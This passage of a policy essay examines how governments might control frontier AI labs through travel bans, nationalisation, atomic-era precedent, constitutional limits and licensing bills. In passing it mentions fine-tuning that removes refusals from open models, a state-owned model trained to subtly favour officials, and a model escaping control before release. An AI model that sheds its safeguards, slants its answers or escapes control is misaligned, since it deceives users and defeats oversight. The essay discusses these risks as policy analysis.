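China has also made it harder for the people who build models to leave. Article 4 of a regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets officials impose travel bans on citizens who break export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes that this type of ban has no fixed time limit. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but need not when national security is at stake.

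Song and Guan, also of Han Kun, say that the article requires a violation, so a person's job or employer is not enough. China appears to go further in practice. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that China has restricted foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. Officials may be relying on an older law that lets them stop anyone who might endanger national security from leaving the country.

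The United States has narrower powers over its engineers. In 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many left their jobs there. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. A researcher who planned to carry model weights to a hostile state could expect similar treatment. But in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Court held that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. A rule that made every engineer at Anthropic ask permission before going abroad would therefore be very unlikely to survive a court challenge.

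## Would owning the company give a government control of its AI?

If Congress bought all of Anthropic's shares at a price the owners accepted, the government would own the company, choose its directors and have access to the weights of every Claude model. However, the engineers could still resign and join OpenAI.

### What the new owner could use

The weights would be the easiest part for the government to use. Officials could copy them and run them on any large enough set of computers without asking anyone at the company. They could also change how the models behave. Researchers have repeatedly used a small amount of extra training to remove refusals from openly published models, so a government that held Claude's weights could make a version that refused less without a legally doubtful order under the Defense Production Act.

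Building the next model is much harder. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), John Hallard drew on several years of technical work at a frontier laboratory to estimate that a model the government obtained would fall behind the best models within three months. Within a year, it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists could run at home.

Hallard leaves the law aside and assumes that the government eventually gets whatever it demands. He imagines the Pentagon forcing Anthropic to produce a version of Claude that never refuses. Nobody goes on strike, but people stop working late and put more in writing to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended. Managers reorganise the teams, which slows everyone else. Investors then lower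 their valuation of the company, and it struggles to pay for its computers. The government guarantees the bills in return for board seats, and brings in security clearances that divide the staff. It ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment, and Hallard chose each step to lead to the next, but some evidence supports parts of it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so they could have joined one immediately. Hallard also points out that Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but its newest models still trailed the leaders in late 2026.

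Hallard's story depends on staff disliking what the government wants, but some would welcome more state control. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present path. If a government took over a laboratory to make it more cautious, the safety researchers who resign first in Hallard's story might be the most willing to stay, while people who had joined to build faster would be more likely to leave.

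The US government could not force the company's employees to stay after a takeover. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that presumed a worker guilty of fraud if they took an advance on wages and then quit. It held that the Thirteenth Amendment bars states from forcing people to work by threatening to imprison them for quitting.

The military draft is an exception, and President Truman tried to use it in May 1946. He had seized the railways to prevent a strike, but the workers walked out anyway. The strike ended while he was asking Congress for power to draft strikers into the army. The House still approved the power that day by 306 votes to 13, but the Senate later rejected it. Even if Congress conscripted AI researchers, it could not make them work well. Hallard notes that nobody can force a researcher to "sprint 80 hours a week".

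The government could do more about the knowledge that departing staff took with them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the earnings from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to. A state-owned laboratory could ask its staff to sign similar agreements, which might keep its methods from competitors. Such agreements would not help it replace the people who left, because much of what they knew was never written down. Hallard describes experiments that succeed or fail for reasons nobody understands, and choices that suit only one laboratory's earlier choices, so a competitor given the documents would know what had been done but not always why.

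Computers are easier to acquire than researchers, though a specialist developer that rents most of its computers depends on cloud companies. Hallard estimates that a government could reassign existing data centres to another laboratory in weeks, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The government would then have a monopoly in practice without owning any AI company, although Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

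Hallard expects staff to lose some of their leverage as laboratories automate their own research. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. He argues that a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but that one run by 15 executives and many AI systems would resemble a defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. He calls waiting for this "nationalization by patience". But a government that waited would probably face a more valuable company, with executives who had much more power to resist.

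### The atomic precedent

The United States once made an entire advanced technology public property. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors, and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The Act banned patents on atomic weapons and cancelled existing ones, with compensation. It also made information about weapons and the production of their fuel secret from the moment anyone discovered it, whoever they worked for.

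Congress had very little to buy, because the government had already paid for almost everything. It had spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, and owned its factories and laboratories. The chemical company Du Pont had built and run the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Act mostly moved this property from the army to the new commission, and contractors kept running it. When the commission took over in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees.

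Private investors paid for today's AI models, so the government would have to buy them, whereas it already owned the nuclear programme in 1946. The models would also be harder to guard than fissionable material, which could not be copied and came from enormous plants that officials could fence and inspect. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares fissionable material to AI chips, and nuclear science to advances in algorithms. On that comparison, the nearest equivalent of the 1946 monopoly would be public ownership of the largest data centres, not of Anthropic or OpenAI.

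The monopoly was also short-lived. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Because these roles conflicted, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

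Mark and Scher are more interested in the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules, as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They warn that a ban on publishing would be a prior restraint, where the government stops speech before it happens, and that courts allow one only when publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Courts have hardly tested the Act's rules. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

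### A state-owned company and the Constitution

Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, so a private AI company can refuse to discuss a subject or ban a user for almost any reason, but a state-owned one could not. The leading case involved Amtrak, and later courts have applied the test from that case to other companies. In 1992 the artist Michael Lebron rented a huge billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes. Amtrak, which controlled the billboard, refused to display the work because it was political.

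The law that created Amtrak said the company was not a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the First Amendment bound Amtrak anyway, because otherwise the government could escape the Constitution by setting up a corporation. Lebron still lost when the case went back to the lower courts, which found that Amtrak could reasonably keep all political advertising off the billboard he had wanted to use.

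The Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail because the government's control of Conrail was due to end as Conrail repaid its loans. An appeal court used the same distinction in 2017 to hold that conservatorship did not make Fannie Mae part of the government. An AI developer that the state controlled for a few years during a rescue might therefore remain private in constitutional terms. If an Act of Congress gave the government permanent ownership of Anthropic and the power to appoint its board, a court would probably treat the company as part of the government, like Amtrak, even though Congress had not created it.

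Such a company could keep many of its content rules, such as a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, because they apply to every user, whatever their opinions. A rule against hateful or offensive requests would be much harder to defend. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering trade marks that disparaged people, holding that giving offence is a viewpoint. If the state company closed a user's account over a hateful or offensive request, the user could sue and might also be entitled to notice and a hearing.

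State ownership would also affect users' privacy. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a public hospital needed a warrant or the patients' consent to test pregnant patients for cocaine and pass the results to the police. The same objection would apply to a state-owned developer that searched conversations for evidence and sent them to the FBI, but not to a private company that did so on its own initiative.

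When the government speaks for itself, it can choose what to say, and the First Amendment does not require it to be balanced. It could therefore avoid the limits on content if judges regarded a state-owned model's answers as its own speech. Officials could train the model to praise their policies, and users would have no First Amendment claim. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Court asked whether the public would take a message to be the government's and how much officials had shaped it. Neither question has an obvious answer for a chatbot that writes something different for every user.

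The company would also lose its freedom to criticise the government. Anthropic won in a California court because the government had punished it for criticising the Pentagon. Government-appointed directors would be very unlikely to bring such a case, and courts generally do not let public bodies assert First Amendment rights against the government.

### The arguments over public ownership

The oldest argument for public ownership of AI companies is that the technology is too dangerous for private companies to control. Charles Jennings, who had worked in AI for years, wrote in a 2023 essay on Portside that runaway systems could disrupt power, food, water and financial markets, and that the United States needed to "nationalize key parts of AI" as well as regulate it. The journalist Spencer Ackerman has also argued for public control of a dangerous technology. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that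 it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system more capable than people will do what they intend, and taking the company's shares would not change that. A government might also rush development. In 2024 a congressional commission on China urged a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, but proposes safeguards for such a project, including a board with legal power to refuse the training of new models, emergency pauses that engineers as well as leaders could trigger, and a protected way for staff to dissent. These are sensible, but Congress could require most of them of private companies.

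Ownership does have an advantage if the main danger is commercial pressure. Schneier on Security, which favours nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, points out that both were founded by people who feared others would develop AI carelessly, and that the market drew them into the same race. A regulator has to keep restraining that commercial incentive, whereas a government that owned the company could remove it by giving up the revenue, though taxpayers would then have to fund the company.

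Another argument for nationalisation is that it would help protect model weights from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. But governments already protect secrets at companies they do not own. For example, federal officials inspect private arms manufacturers, which must follow security rules for classified designs. A single national project would also put the most valuable weights in one place, and governments lose secrets too. Hackers published some of the National Security Agency's hacking tools in 2017, and within weeks other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disabled computers in British hospitals.

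Governments can share the wealth that AI creates without owning AI companies. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright ownership and government stakes, and would use broad taxes instead. From the other side of politics, Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* agrees with the senator that concentrated wealth and control are the most urgent danger from AI, but rejects his 50% stake. Supporters of a stake can point out that a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that is losing money while its value soars, but the government can still tax its investors' gains when they sell.

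David Sacks makes the most serious case against ownership. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that a government-owned AI would "curate reality", rewriting history, watching Americans and making benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thought conservatives should fear it more than a central bank digital currency. The title of Roytburg (2026), *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'*, suggests that the former New York mayor, who is no ally of Sacks, has made a similar objection.

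A supporter of public ownership could answer that the First Amendment would bind a state-owned company, while officials can pressure private companies with less risk of a lawsuit. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who said officials had pushed social media platforms to remove their posts lost because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms, were responsible. Someone censored by a state-owned chatbot would not have that difficulty. This answer works for an open ban, but a model that subtly favoured the government would be much harder to expose, because users rarely see the answers other people get and the government would own the evidence about training. Sacks seems right on this point, and the danger grows with the number of people who rely on one model.

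Thierer mainly objects that government ownership would weaken innovation. Officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects established companies to use their political connections to keep newcomers out. Defenders of public projects can cite the atomic bomb, the early internet and GPS, but private investors would not have financed those at the time, whereas AI developers have had no trouble raising private money. Someone worried about AI might want a slower laboratory, but taking over Anthropic alone would mainly slow Anthropic. To slow the whole field, a government would have to buy every leading developer at home and also reach an agreement with China.

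Like the critics of government stakes, Thierer worries that regulators will become too close to the firms they back. The abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests separating the owner from the regulator. This helps only if the regulator can refuse the owner, which may be difficult because both would answer to the same president.

### Control without ownership

A licensing law would avoid most of these problems. It would apply to every developer at once, and the government would probably owe no compensation. Several such bills are before Congress. Unlike the White House's current clearance of models, they would not depend on companies' agreement.

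| Bill | Position in early December 2026 | Who would check the models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | The release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised House bill | Independent verification organisations | A dangerous model, though there would be no binding federal safety standards |
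| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | An unacceptably dangerous release, or development faster than set limits |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders and Casar) | Unveiled in September | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Advanced development until rules exist, and superintelligence permanently |

Schiff's bill is the newest, announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service. An earlier text of Trahan's bill set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A violation lasting a year would bring a fine of at most $365 million, which a company worth more than $1 trillion might decide to pay. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead punish violations with prison, for up to 20 years in some cases. It defines superintelligence as a system that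 exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Experts would argue about whether a particular model met either description, and might do so after it was too late.

SAFE AI would come closest to giving the government an owner's control. Hashim and colleagues report that evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. Testing before internal use matters because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a model can be stolen or escape control before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others.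 The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls these rules "a floor – not a ceiling", and none of the three newer bills would override stricter state laws.

Narrower bills would give the government specific means of control. One, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Another would require developers to provide model weights and the software needed to run them so that the National Security Agency could test the models, but developers could release them without waiting for the tests (King & Spalding, *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*).

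Developers would probably challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher think it would survive if officials followed proper procedures. They start from the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The judges distinguished source code, which programmers read, from machine code, which only instructs a computer. Weights look more like machine code, so the First Amendment may not protect them, though it probably protects the algorithms. If it did protect weights, the government could adopt the safeguards that the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. An AI regulator would struggle most to decide quickly, because it takes time to test a model that nobody fully understands.

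A licence can stop a company from doing something, but it cannot make the company build a model for the army or work on a medicine that nobody will pay for. A government that wanted those things could sign a contract, or use the Defense Production Act within its limits. It would need ownership mainly to decide the whole direction of a laboratory's research, which is the kind of control that depends most on researchers agreeing to stay.

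Like Sanders's tax on shares, these bills will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass them. They would then have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. SAFE AI would let the commerce secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of its other rules would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, those rules would apply from the autumn of 2028.
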